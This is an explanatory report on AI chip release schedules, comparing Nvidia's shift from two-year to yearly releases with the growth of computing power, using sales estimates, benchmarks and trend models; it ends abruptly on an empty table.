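# Yearly AI Chip Releases and the Growth of Computing Power

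## AI chips, their release schedules and the measures of compute

AI chips, or AI accelerators, are processors for the arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia, the American company that sells the most of them, used to release a new generation roughly every two years, and in 2024 it promised to release one every year. A new chip adds computing power ("compute") only once factories produce it in quantity and buyers install it, so yearly releases may not give AI developers more compute. Even if they do, models may not improve faster, because compute is only one of the things that make a model better.

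### What an accelerator does

Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. Few of these operations depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can do many of them at once. AI chips, also called accelerators, are designed to do this, which makes them faster at this work but much less flexible than ordinary processors. The best-known are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, which developed from chips for computer graphics), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Engineers measure their speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research institute Epoch AI, reports that the five largest designers had delivered about 20 million of these chips by late 2025. About half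 were Nvidia's, and they provided more than 66% of the total computing capacity.

A chip's speed depends on precision, the number of bits that represent each number. More bits make a number more exact but require more storage and computation, and as a rough rule halving the bits doubles the operations per second. AI developers have found that their models still work with less exact numbers, and over the past decade the common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Comparisons between chips therefore need to use the same precision, since the same chip looks about twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8. Part of the past improvement in chips came from these smaller formats, but Epoch AI judges that developers had captured most of the easy gains by 2025, so they will probably contribute less in the future.

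Arithmetic units sit idle when data reaches them too slowly, so designers place high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast, stacked kind of memory, right beside the processor. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of it. They ship it to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures nearly all leading AI chips. TSMC then joins the processor and memory into one unit, a step called advanced packaging. Growth in chip output depends on all of these firms expanding together.

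How much memory matters depends on the task. Training compute is used to make a model, and inference compute is used to run it for users afterwards. Arithmetic speed usually limits training, but inference often has to wait for data from memory, because a language model generates its answer one piece at a time and has to fetch its stored numbers again for each piece.

Large buyers now seldom install chips one at a time. Blackwell, Nvidia's 2024 generation, usually comes as a rack-scale system, a cabinet of linked chips that works as one machine. The most common, the NVL72, holds 72 GPUs. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) lists price estimates for it from $2.6 million to $3.5 million. You et al. also note that each Blackwell GPU contains two processor dies, and that Nvidia has at times counted each die as a GPU. Nvidia's figure of 6 million Blackwell GPUs shipped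 through October 2025 therefore meant 3 million by the ordinary count.

### H100-equivalents, new capacity and installed stock

AI chips differ so much in performance that the number of chips is a poor measure of compute. The common unit is the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying the ratio by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

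H100-equivalents are based on chips' rated arithmetic speed, so they can miss other improvements between releases. In 2024 Nvidia began selling the H200, a successor to the H100 with the same arithmetic speed but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. The H200 counts as exactly one H100-equivalent, although a buyer who runs large models gains from the extra memory. Epoch AI therefore regards the conversion as most accurate for training. Epoch AI's *AI chips* (Jason Li, November 2026) found that capacity for agentic inference, the running of models that carry out long tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A count in H100-equivalents may thus understate how much new chips improve the running of models, even where it measures their value for training fairly.

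Figures for computing power also differ in whether they measure new capacity, the computing power of the chips sold in a period, or the installed stock, the total in existence or in use. If the stock starts at 10 million H100-equivalents and sales add 5 million in one year and 10 million in the next, new capacity doubles between the two years, while the stock rises by two thirds, from 15 million to 25 million. A faster release schedule, if it has any effect, should therefore appear in new capacity first and in the stock more gradually. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents when the institute launched its sales database.

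That total includes chips that have been delivered to customers but are not yet running in a data center, and it does not subtract chips that owners have retired. Epoch AI considers the effect of retired chips minor, because sales have grown so quickly that the last two years of shipments would make up most of the stock even if no chip ever wore out.

The sales figures are also estimates. Chip companies do not regularly publish unit sales, so You and colleagues mostly divide a company's reported revenue by an estimated price per chip. Nvidia has provided one check by reporting that it sold 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Both figures are rounded, however, and the researchers estimate Hopper revenue at about $126 billion. In most of their 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound, so a modest change in growth from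 one quarter to the next could go undetected.

### Two ways to break down new capacity

New capacity is a product, and there are two useful ways to write it. The first counts chips:

New capacity = chips sold × performance per chip

Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to an estimate by Venkat Somala and Josh You that Epoch AI published that November. The chips averaged 2.5 H100-equivalents each, for a total of 2 million. Compute shipments had doubled since the previous quarter while the number of chips rose by about 65%, so the average chip was about 21% more powerful (1.65 × 1.21 ≈ 2). Larger volume therefore contributed more to the doubling than better chips did, even though Google was moving to more powerful chips that quarter.

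The second identity follows the money:

New capacity = spending × price-performance

Price-performance is the computing power that a dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that in the second quarter of 2022, buyers spent $2.7 billion on the A100, then Nvidia's leading chip, at about $12,000 each. An A100 has 0.32 times the computing power of an H100, the chip that followed it, so buyers received about 71,000 H100-equivalents, or 26 per million dollars. The H100 cost about twice as much per chip, $25,000 in the same data, but a million dollars spent on it bought 40 H100-equivalents, about 50% more.

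That gain depends on Nvidia's prices as well as its engineering. You et al. estimate that the typical H100 price in 2023, a year of reported shortage, was closer to $30,700. At that price, the advantage over the A100 shrinks from a half to about a quarter. A seller with few competitors can capture part of each generation's improvement by charging more, and the buyer's compute then grows by less than the specifications suggest.

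Both identities give the same total but divide the causes differently. Neither includes the release schedule as a term, so a yearly schedule can speed up the growth of compute only through one of the factors. It can make performance per chip or per dollar rise faster, let factories deliver more chips, or lead customers to spend more. A change in one factor can also change the others. For example, a new chip with more memory uses more of the limited supply of HBM, so manufacturers may produce fewer of them.

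### From two years to one

The two-year schedule was always more of an average than a rule. *Nvidia Picks Up The Pace For Datacenter Roadmaps* (Morgan, 2023), an article in the trade publication The Next Platform, lists the dates on which Nvidia introduced its data-center architectures, or redesigned chip families. The sequence below adds Blackwell, which Nvidia unveiled in March 2024.

| Architecture | Main AI chip | Unveiled | Months since the previous one |
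|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal | P100 | April 2016 | – |
| Volta | V100 | May 2017 | 13 |
| Ampere | A100 | May 2020 | 36 |
| Hopper | H100 | March 2022 | 22 |
| Blackwell | B200 | March 2024 | 24 |

The mean gap is just under 24 months, but Volta came little more than a year after Pascal, and Ampere came three years after Volta. Buyers also had to wait after each unveiling. You et al. date the first H100 shipments to autumn 2022 and the first Blackwell shipments to late 2024, both more than half a year after Nvidia unveiled the chips.

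Nvidia published its plan for a yearly schedule in an October 2023 investor presentation, before the plan's best-known announcement. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Roadmap Hints At An Annual GPU Architecture Release Cadence* noted at the time that one slide was headed "from two-year rhythm to one-year rhythm". According to CRN's *Nvidia AI Chip Releases Move To ‘One-Year Rhythm’ With H100 Successors*, the slide showed the H200 and a first Blackwell chip, the B100, in 2024, then an unnamed chip with the placeholder "X100" in 2025. An Nvidia spokesperson told CRN that the company had already shown the roadmap to investors in private meetings.

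Morgan thought a yearly pace was sensible given the demand for AI, but hard to maintain without some delays. He suspected that the H200 was a stopgap against a competing chip from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in general-purpose accelerators, and that the new roadmap might partly serve to cover a delay to Blackwell. Design times give some support to his doubt about the pace. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* puts the design time for a leading AI chip at a year or longer, so a company that releases one every year must work on several at once.

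The schedule became more widely known in the spring of 2024. On an earnings call in May, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors that another chip would follow Blackwell and that "we are on a one-year rhythm", CIO Dive reported. *Nvidia says next-gen AI platform Rubin to come in 2026* (King and Savov, 2024) reported that Huang, in a keynote speech before the Computex trade show in Taiwan on 2 June, announced an improved Blackwell, called Blackwell Ultra, for 2025 and a new platform, Rubin, for 2026. He also extended the yearly schedule to networking equipment, according to Data Center Dynamics, which fit his description of the whole data center as the product.

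Huang promised a new product every year, but not necessarily a new architecture. Constellation Research's *Nvidia outlines roadmap including Rubin GPU platform, new Arm-based CPU Vera* observed that new platforms fell in even-numbered years and enhancements in odd ones, with Rubin Ultra due in 2027. These enhancements are mid-cycle upgrades, meaning improved versions of an existing architecture, as the H200 was of Hopper. The plan for 2025 had also changed since the investor presentation. Morgan had taken the X100 to be another new architecture, coming soon after Blackwell, but by June 2024 the roadmap had an upgrade of Blackwell instead. The roadmap puts Rubin two years after Blackwell, which matches the average gap between architectures since 2016. Nvidia's change was to add a regular upgrade between architectures, and the amount of compute these upgrades add varies widely.

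Rivals AMD and Google kept a similar pace, each releasing a new or improved AI chip every year from 2023 to 2025, according to the release dates in You and colleagues. Rubin has since reached the market and generated $20 billion of revenue in the quarter that Nvidia reported in November 2026, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

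Analysts disagree about what sets the pace of compute growth. Some think yearly chip releases speed it up, because buyers get each improvement sooner and get more compute per dollar. Others think yearly releases bring smaller improvements more often, leaving the steady long-run rate of improvement unchanged. A third group thinks growth is limited by how many chips factories can make and data centers can power and afford, so the release date of a new design matters little while demand exceeds supply.

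## The case that yearly chips speed up compute growth

Nvidia makes this case itself, and it starts from electricity. A data center can draw only as many megawatts as its grid connection and equipment allow. Once it reaches that limit, it can produce more only by getting more work from each watt:

Output of a site = power available × work per watt

Nvidia told investors on a February 2026 earnings call that "every data center is power-constrained" and that customers choose their designs by performance per watt, according to VectorShift's copy of the call. Performance is usually measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads or writes. AI companies sell tokens, and Huang argued on the same call that compute and revenue are essentially the same thing, Gerut (2026) reported in Fortune. Nvidia's *2026 Highlights* (2026), a slide deck about its spring conference, states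 that tokens per second per watt "translate directly into revenue".

Suppose a company opens a 100-megawatt site every year, and engineers double the computing power per watt every year. With yearly releases, each new site has twice the computing power of the one before. If Nvidia released the same improvements only every second year, half of the sites would open with chips a year behind the latest design. Those sites would have half the computing power they could have had until their owner replaced the chips.

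Nvidia also uses the argument to defend its prices. In a talk published in Chinese translation by Andy730 as *英伟达副总裁Ian Buck*, Nvidia vice president Ian Buck said that the best way to make tokens cheaper is to raise performance each generation rather than cut GPU prices, because higher output spreads the cost of the whole data center over more tokens. He cited gains of 10 to 30 times, far more than the rise in the chips' arithmetic speed.

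### Where the gains come from

The table compares Nvidia's systems per GPU, counting each package as one GPU. The GB200 and GB300 combine Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra GPUs, respectively, with Nvidia's CPU in a 72-GPU rack. The B200 and B300 are the same two generations in ordinary eight-GPU servers. One petaFLOP/s is a million billion operations per second.

| System | Peak speed at 4 bits | Memory | Memory bandwidth | GPUs on one fast link | Power per GPU |
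|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | None (2 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits) | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 8 | 0.7 kW (chip alone) |
| GB200 | 10 petaFLOP/s | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | 72 | 2–2.5 kW (share of site) |
| GB300 | 15 petaFLOP/s | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 72 | 2–2.5 kW (share of site) |
| Rubin | 50 petaFLOP/s | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | 72 | 3.4 kW (share of site) |
| Rubin Ultra (planned, 2027) | 100 petaFLOP/s | 1 TB | 32 TB/s | 144 | – |
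| Feynman (planned, 2028) | – | – | – | Up to 1,152 | – |

The 4-bit speeds and the plans for Rubin Ultra come from The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia*, published in March 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs*, Nvidia had by then announced stacked dies, custom memory and optical links between racks for Feynman, but had not announced its speed.

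From GB300 to Rubin, peak 4-bit speed rises 3.3 times per GPU but only 2 to 2.5 times per watt, because each Rubin GPU uses more power. The power figures include each GPU's share of CPUs, networking and cooling, and are inferred from *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026), a cost analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. It estimates that Rubin costs $3.57 per GPU-hour to own and run, and $4.18 per million tokens when each user receives 350 tokens per second. Together these imply that a GPU produces about 237 tokens per second. At the same speed per user, a megawatt yields 70,703 tokens per second, so each GPU uses about 3.4 kilowatts. The analysis gives rounder figures for the two Blackwell racks, which imply 2 to 2.5 kilowatts per GPU.

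Part of the gain comes from using more silicon. Lithography machines can print only about 858 square millimetres in one exposure, so a larger processor needs several dies in one package. The H100 has one die, Blackwell and Rubin have two, and Nvidia plans four for Rubin Ultra. A finer manufacturing process also fits more transistors onto each die. Rubin has 336 billion transistors, about 62% more than GB300, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*. But more silicon draws more power, so a site at its power limit benefits only if each operation takes less energy.

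Lower precision adds to the gain, because the H100's arithmetic units go down to 8 bits and Blackwell's to 4. Ibarra and colleagues report that Rubin performs twice as many 4-bit and 8-bit operations per clock cycle as Blackwell. Rubin can also store a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, as 3-bit codes that point to values in a small lookup table. The researchers calculate that this would shrink the weights of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, from about 1,488 gigabytes to 1,094, so they would fit on four Rubin GPUs instead of six.

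Some of these methods may reduce accuracy. At Rubin's launch, Nvidia (2026) described the 50 petaFLOP/s as an inference speed, with "adaptive compression" in the hardware. One compression method that Rubin supports discards two of every four intermediate values. Ibarra and colleagues noted in July that Nvidia had published no data on how this affects a model's answers.

Memory bandwidth has improved almost as much as arithmetic speed. Rubin uses HBM4, which doubles the width of the connection between memory and processor. Together with a new memory controller, this gives Rubin 2.8 times Blackwell's bandwidth, according to Nvidia. AIScroll's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Enters Full Production* puts Rubin at 6.6 times the H100's bandwidth and 8.8 times its 8-bit arithmetic speed.

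Faster links let more GPUs work as one. Within a Blackwell rack, Nvidia's NVLink connection carries 900 gigabytes per second in each direction per GPU, compared with at most 100 over the network between servers. Rubin doubles the NVLink figure. This matters most for mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many sub-networks ("experts") and use only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek R1, one such model, has about 670 billion parameters. Splitting one copy across 32 GPUs instead of 8 reduces the parameters each GPU has to store and read from about 84 billion to about 21 billion, which leaves more time and memory for users' requests.

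SemiAnalysis' InferenceX benchmark can isolate the effect of the links because B200 servers and GB200 racks use the same generation of GPU. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) found in *InferenceX v2* that at 60 tokens per second per user, each GPU in the rack produced almost three times as many tokens as one in a server. At 130 tokens per second, the advantage nearly disappeared because the groups of requests were small enough for eight GPUs to handle.

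Nvidia calls the remaining source of improvement "co-design", by which it means developing the GPU, CPU, switches and network chips together. In Rubin, for example, a GPU can track the arrival of data from another GPU with fewer messages. Nvidia reports that power supplies with built-in energy storage reduce the rack's short peaks in demand by about 20%. It also claims that its power-management system lets operators install up to 40% more GPUs within the same power budget, which would raise a site's output without any change to the chip.

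### What the inference benchmarks measure

A chip's inference speed depends on how many users' requests the provider processes together. Processing more at once produces more tokens in total but makes each user wait longer, so benchmarks plot a curve of total output against the speed each user gets. Patel and colleagues found that a typical provider of DeepSeek R1 delivered about 35 tokens per second per user in early 2026. By July, according to Ibarra and colleagues, 150 tokens per second was about 50% faster than the premium "fast modes" of leading models.

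InferenceX tests close to 1,000 GPUs with open-source software and repeats the tests as the software improves. Its original tests use requests of fixed length, for example 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. In February 2026, at 116 tokens per second per user, a GB300 rack running DeepSeek R1 at 4 bits produced up to 100 times as many tokens per GPU as a well-tuned H100 system at 8 bits. With both at 8 bits, it produced up to 65 times as many. Blackwell costs more, but Patel and colleagues still found that it produced 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar at 40 tokens per second per user and 65 times as many at 116.

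SemiAnalysis added AgentX in August 2026 because fixed-length requests no longer resembled most traffic. An AI agent works on a task over many turns and usually resends its growing history at each turn. For *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) collected 393 sessions in which SemiAnalysis had used the coding agent Claude Code. They removed the content but kept the lengths, timing and repetition of the requests, then replayed the sessions on each system. In the runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output.

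Nvidia reports that on this workload, GB300 produces up to 15 times as much output per megawatt as the H200 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and roughly 80 times as much with the larger Kimi K3. It also reports that Rubin produces up to 30 times the output of GB300 at 160 tokens per second per user. Nvidia measured the Rubin result itself, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed it when Nvidia published it in August.

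AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis, holds the quality of service fixed instead. It replays coding tasks of up to 200 turns, adding agents until responses become too slow, and reports how many agents a system can serve per megawatt. According to Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), the test keeps most of its tasks secret so that companies cannot tune their systems to them, and it counts only the measured power of the GPU and its memory.

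According to Nvidia's account of the results, GB300 served 61,400 agents per megawatt with DeepSeek V4 Pro at 30 tokens per second per agent, about 24 times the H200's 2,600. Per GPU, it served 57.5 agents to the H200's 1.4, or 41 times as many. Dividing the per-GPU figures by the per-megawatt figures gives a power draw of about 0.94 kilowatts for a GB300 GPU and 0.54 for an H200, so the newer chip used less than twice as much power.

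### Why output rises faster than arithmetic

Gains of this size are possible because part of a chip's work is the same however many users it serves. For each new token, it reads the model's weights from memory once for the whole group of users, then reads each user's own context. Both reads must fit within the time allowed by the speed promised to users, so the time left after reading the weights determines how many users the chip can serve at once.

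In a simplified example, each GPU has to read 25 gigabytes of weights per token, and memory bandwidth is the only limit. The H100's bandwidth is 3.35 terabytes per second, and Blackwell's is 8.

| Speed per user | Time per token | H100: data left for users | Blackwell: data left for users | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens/s | 20 ms | 42 GB | 135 GB | 3.2 |
| 100 tokens/s | 10 ms | 8.5 GB | 55 GB | 6.5 |
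| 125 tokens/s | 8 ms | 1.8 GB | 39 GB | 22 |

The newer chip has 2.4 times the bandwidth of the older one in every row, but it can serve up to 22 times as many users. Above 134 tokens per second, the older chip cannot serve anyone, so the ratio is undefined. Other improvements increase this advantage further. If the newer chip also stores its weights in half the space, its advantage at 125 tokens per second rises to about 29 times as many users.

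Memory capacity works the same way, which helps explain why AA-AgentPerf found such a large gain at a modest speed. Even at 4 bits per weight, DeepSeek V4 Pro takes up about 800 of the 1,128 gigabytes in an eight-GPU H200 server, leaving about 40 gigabytes per GPU for the agents' long histories. Spreading one copy over a GB300 rack would leave about 277 gigabytes per GPU. Quilici and colleagues likewise attribute the H200's weak results under heavy load to its lack of memory.

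These gains are real for a provider that needs the speed or runs a very large model, but they don't measure how much more computing a new chip does in general.

### Favorable comparisons and the share of software

One objection is that vendors quote results at the speed where their new chip looks best. In *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, Nvidia tells power-limited operators that the AgentX result means 30 times as much agentic work for the same energy, but this holds only at the speed Nvidia tested.

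Ibarra and colleagues examined a similar claim in July, when the cloud company CoreWeave reported that Rubin produced 10 times as much per megawatt as GB200. CoreWeave had tested a pre-production rack with DeepSeek R1 and compared it with GB200 results from 2025. They set the same Rubin data against GB300 with current software:

| Speed per user | Rubin compared with GB200, 2025 software | Rubin compared with GB300, July 2026 software |
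|---|---|---|
| Low speeds | Under 3 times | About 2 times |
| 150 tokens/s | About 10 times | Between 2 and 4 times |
| 200 tokens/s | About 6 times | About 4 times |
| 300 tokens/s | GB200 cannot reach this speed | 5.4 times |
| 350 tokens/s | Only Rubin can serve users | Only Rubin can serve users |

At speeds up to 100 tokens per second, where most providers operate, the advantage over GB300 stayed near 2 times, close to the rise in arithmetic per watt. It reached 5.4 times at the high end because GB300 was at the fastest speed it can sustain, as the simplified example would predict.

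The first column also shows how much software choice matters. Nvidia told investors in February that software alone had made GB200 up to five times faster within four months, a gain as large as that from a new generation of chips. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes a program called TileRT that serves each user about three times as fast on one B200 server as standard software does on a GB300 rack. Comparing a new chip with last year's results for the old one therefore credits the hardware with software gains that owners of the old chip have also received.

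Even when two chips are tested on the same date, unequal tuning can distort the comparison. Nvidia configured the GB300 system for AA-AgentPerf, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 itself and warned that the H200 may have more room to improve. Quilici and colleagues also note that developers had not focused on optimizing Hopper chips for Kimi K3, so Nvidia's 80-fold figure for that model is a poor guide to the difference in hardware.

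The bias can also favor the older chip. Rubin's software was still immature in July, and Ibarra and colleagues expect the chip's lead to grow. They also report that Rubin can run code written for Blackwell, whereas engineers had to rewrite Hopper's code from scratch for Blackwell. Smaller steps between generations may therefore let buyers make good use of a new chip sooner, which supports the case for frequent releases.

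Nvidia's argument still holds after these corrections, but the gains are smaller. At ordinary speeds, a site with Rubin produces about twice as many tokens per megawatt as one with GB300, and the advantage is larger if the site sells fast responses or long agent sessions. The gain per dollar is lower because Rubin costs about 50% more per GPU-hour than GB300. At speeds up to 100 tokens per second, GB200's tokens cost about 1.5 times as much as Rubin's.

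Training benefits less from new chips than inference does, because training depends more on arithmetic. Rubin first appeared in MLPerf, an industry benchmark suite, in November 2026. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports more than 10 times the previous generation's throughput per watt for agentic inference. In the training tests, Nvidia (2026) measured up to twice the performance of Blackwell Ultra. This gap fits Epoch AI's estimate that the world's capacity for agentic inference has grown faster than its 8-bit compute.

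The evidence is weakest for the mid-cycle upgrades that came with the yearly schedule. Blackwell Ultra's specifications make it 1.5 times as fast as Blackwell at 4 bits and no faster at 8 bits. In February 2026, Patel and colleagues found it only 1.1 times as fast at 4 bits but up to 1.5 times as fast at 8 bits, and suggested that immature software might explain the low 4-bit result. On AgentX, the B300 and B200 performed similarly per dollar with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the B300's extra memory let it serve more users at once.

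Rubin Ultra should bring a larger step, with twice Rubin's 4-bit speed per package. But it would have twice as many dies, so each die would be no faster, and bandwidth per die would fall from 11 to 8 terabytes per second. Based on the published plans, a site with a fixed power supply would gain mainly from Rubin Ultra's larger memory and 144-GPU rack, unless Nvidia also reduces the energy each die uses.

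## The case that a yearly schedule changes timing more than trend

Weak mid-cycle upgrades are to be expected if the yearly schedule only divides the same progress into more steps. Buyers would get each improvement sooner, but over a decade chips would improve no faster than on the old schedule. Any forecast that extends a long-run trend without a term for the release schedule also implies that the schedule doesn't change the long-run rate. Epoch AI, for example, finds that performance per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, and that Blackwell continues the pattern.

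### The gain from a shorter wait

Suppose engineers improve the best available design by a factor of r every year, whatever the release schedule, and each chip stays on sale for T years. A customer who buys on release day gets the latest design, while one who buys just before the next release gets a design that is T years old. If customers buy at a steady pace, the average purchase is T/2 years behind. Going from two years to one therefore cuts the average delay from a year to six months, and the gain is six months of progress:

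One-time gain = r^(1/2) = √r

Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of the chips sold each quarter has grown by 49% a year since 2023, excluding gains that come only from halving the number of bits per value. With r = 1.49, the gain is √1.49 ≈ 1.22, or 22%. The table shows the performance of the newest chip on sale under each schedule, starting from 1.

| Year | Two-year schedule | Yearly schedule | Advantage of yearly releases |
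|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | None |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.49 | 49% |
| 2 | 2.22 | 2.22 | None |
| 3 | 2.22 | 3.31 | 49% |
| 4 | 4.93 | 4.93 | None |

On a two-year schedule, buyers get 49% more computing power every second year and no increase in the years between. This averages 22% a year, since the geometric mean of 1.49 and 1 is 1.22. Over four years, computing power grows by the same factor on both the yearly and two-year schedules.

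This one-time gain lasts, so the same budget buys about 22% more computing power on average in all later years. If the whole gain came in a single year, growth would be 82% that year (1.49 × 1.22) and then fall back to 49%. A forecaster who took 82% as the new trend would soon greatly overestimate the supply of compute.

The size of the one-time gain depends on several assumptions. Epoch AI's 90% interval for yearly growth, 36% to 66%, implies a gain of 17% to 29%. Its growth estimate may already include part of that gain, because it covers the years in which Nvidia changed its schedule. Customers also have not bought at a steady pace. If spending doubles every year, more purchases come late in each cycle, when the chip on sale is oldest. Shortening the cycle then cuts the average delay from 1.22 years to 0.56 and raises the gain to about 30%.

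The calculation also assumes that each release contains a full year of progress and immediately replaces the previous chip. If either assumption is wrong, the gain is smaller.

### What would raise the rate itself

Growth speeds up permanently only if r rises, meaning that engineers improve designs faster. More research spending could raise r, although doubling the spending may not double the number of ideas.

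Adding design teams has a less certain effect. If a company divides its existing engineers into two teams that release in alternate years, each release contains less new work and r stays the same. r rises only if the company hires more engineers or the teams become more productive. More frequent releases could lower r, because every chip needs its own testing and software, which takes engineers away from new designs.

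Faster adoption of new manufacturing processes would also help, but Nvidia depends on TSMC for those. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia enterprise GPU and CPU roadmaps*, the H100 and H200 use TSMC's 4N process, and both Blackwell generations use the closely related 4NP. Nvidia moves to a 3-nanometer process with Rubin and plans to stay on it for Rubin Ultra. Two yearly releases thus share each process, and releasing chips more often does not make the next process arrive sooner.

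### New architectures and mid-cycle upgrades

Yearly releases are also less new than Nvidia's announcements suggest. HotHardware recalled in 2023 that Nvidia used to release new GPUs every year, though not always with a new architecture. Data-center chips show a similar pattern. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) lists the fastest data-center GPU that Nvidia released in each year from 2017 to 2025, with no year missing. Between new architectures, Nvidia released improved versions of existing chips, such as a V100 with twice the memory in 2018 and an H100 with 94 gigabytes in 2023.

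The next table shows how much each recent chip improved on the one before it, per package. It combines the roadmap figures from Tom's Hardware with Wccftech's specifications for Rubin. The last column compares each chip's speed at the lowest precision it supports, the figure Nvidia usually advertises.

| New chip | Dies per package | Gain at 16 bits | Gain at 8 bits | Gain at lowest precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
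| H200 | 1 | None | None | None |
| B200 | 2 | 2.5 times | 2.5 times | 5 times (from 8 bits to 4) |
| B300 | 2 | None | None | 1.5 times |
| Rubin | 2 | 1.6 times | 3.5 times | 3.3 times |
| Rubin Ultra (planned) | 4 | – | – | 2 times |

At 16 bits, neither the H200 nor the B300 was faster than its predecessor. A developer who needs that precision still waits two years for faster arithmetic, so the one-time gain is zero. At 4 bits, the B300 is 1.5 times as fast as its predecessor, and buyers have it for about half of the Blackwell cycle. The one-time gain is therefore a factor of √1.5, or again about 22%.

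Nvidia got the B300's extra 4-bit speed partly by removing many of the 64-bit arithmetic units, which scientific simulations need, and using the space for 4-bit and 6-bit units (Patel, Xie and Nishball, *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, 2025). The chip's 64-bit speed fell from 40 teraFLOP/s to 1.3. This is a good trade for AI companies, but Nvidia can hardly repeat it, because few 64-bit units remain.

In the 2025 roadmap, Rubin Ultra had twice as many dies as Rubin and twice the speed, but it also used twice the power, 3,600 watts per package instead of 1,800, so speed per watt would not change.

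Mid-cycle upgrades bring improvements in memory and other areas that arithmetic speed doesn't measure. Patel and colleagues report that the B300 computes exponentials 2.5 times as fast as the B200. Language models need these for attention, the step that relates each token to the ones before it. On Hopper chips at 8 bits, the exponentials took as many clock cycles as the matrix multiplications, so speeding up multiplication alone would have left much of the work as slow as before. The B300 also came with a network card twice as fast as the previous one.

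Nvidia's headline figures make progress hard to follow because the company changes how it measures them. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) reports Nvidia's claim that Rubin is five times as fast as Blackwell. That is correct for 4-bit inference, but Rubin is 3.5 times as fast for 4-bit training and 1.6 times as fast at 16 bits.

Nvidia also often quotes speeds with sparsity, a feature that skips half of the multiplications when at least two of every four values are zero. This raises the H100's quoted 16-bit speed from 989 to 1,979 teraFLOP/s, although Patel and colleagues write that no one uses the feature. In 2025 Nvidia named a rack of 72 Rubin packages the "NVL144" because it was counting dies as GPUs, but it has since gone back to NVL72.

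The trend depends on the numerical precision at which speed is measured. From the H100 in 2022 to Rubin in 2026, speed per package grew by about 42% a year at 16 bits, 72% at 8 bits, and 124% at the lowest precision available.

### Long-run growth in performance per chip

Del Sozzo and colleagues, who work at MIT, tried to measure the trend on a consistent basis. They collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-center GPUs released from the mid-2000s through 2025, and fitted a curve with constant yearly growth:

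Speed = α × e^(βt)

Here t is the year, α and β are fitted, and the doubling time is ln 2 / β. For 16-bit arithmetic, speed grew by 62% a year and doubled every 1.43 years, or every 1.27 years with sparsity. Memory bandwidth doubled about every 3.4 years. Release prices took about five years to double, so 16-bit speed per dollar grew by 41% a year.

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), an older and much-cited paper, estimated a longer doubling time of 2.3 years, based on 47 accelerators that researchers had used for machine learning since 2010. The estimates differ mainly because they treat number formats differently. Epoch AI tracked speed at 32 bits on ordinary arithmetic units. It separately counted the gain from moving to 16 bits on tensor cores, the matrix-multiplication units that Nvidia introduced in 2017, and estimated that gain at roughly ten times.

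Del Sozzo and colleagues include that jump in the trend. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so the researchers use 32-bit speeds for the early chips and tensor-core speeds from 2017 on. They argue that the two kinds of unit compete for the same space on a chip, so it makes little sense to track them separately. They also limit their data to Nvidia's data-center GPUs, whereas Epoch AI mixed vendors and types of chip.

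Over 18 years, doubling every 2.3 years multiplies speed by about 230, while doubling every 1.43 years multiplies it by about 6,200, which is 27 times as much. The tenfold gain that Epoch AI counted separately explains most of this gap, leaving a factor of less than three for the choice of chips and other differences. Epoch AI's more recent figure for machine-learning performance per chip, growth of about 1.6 times a year since 2015, nearly matches the MIT result.

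Both are well below "Huang's law", Nvidia's claim of a thousandfold gain in eight years. The claim compares the P100 of 2016 (19 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits) with the B200 of 2024 (20,000 teraFLOP/s at 4 bits with sparsity). Sparsity accounts for a factor of 2 in that gain, lower precision for a factor of 4, and the second die for a factor of 2. The remaining factor of about 66, or 69% a year, includes the introduction of tensor cores.

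Each of these rates gives a different value for the one-time gain from yearly releases:

| Measure of progress | Growth per year | One-time gain |
|---|---|---|
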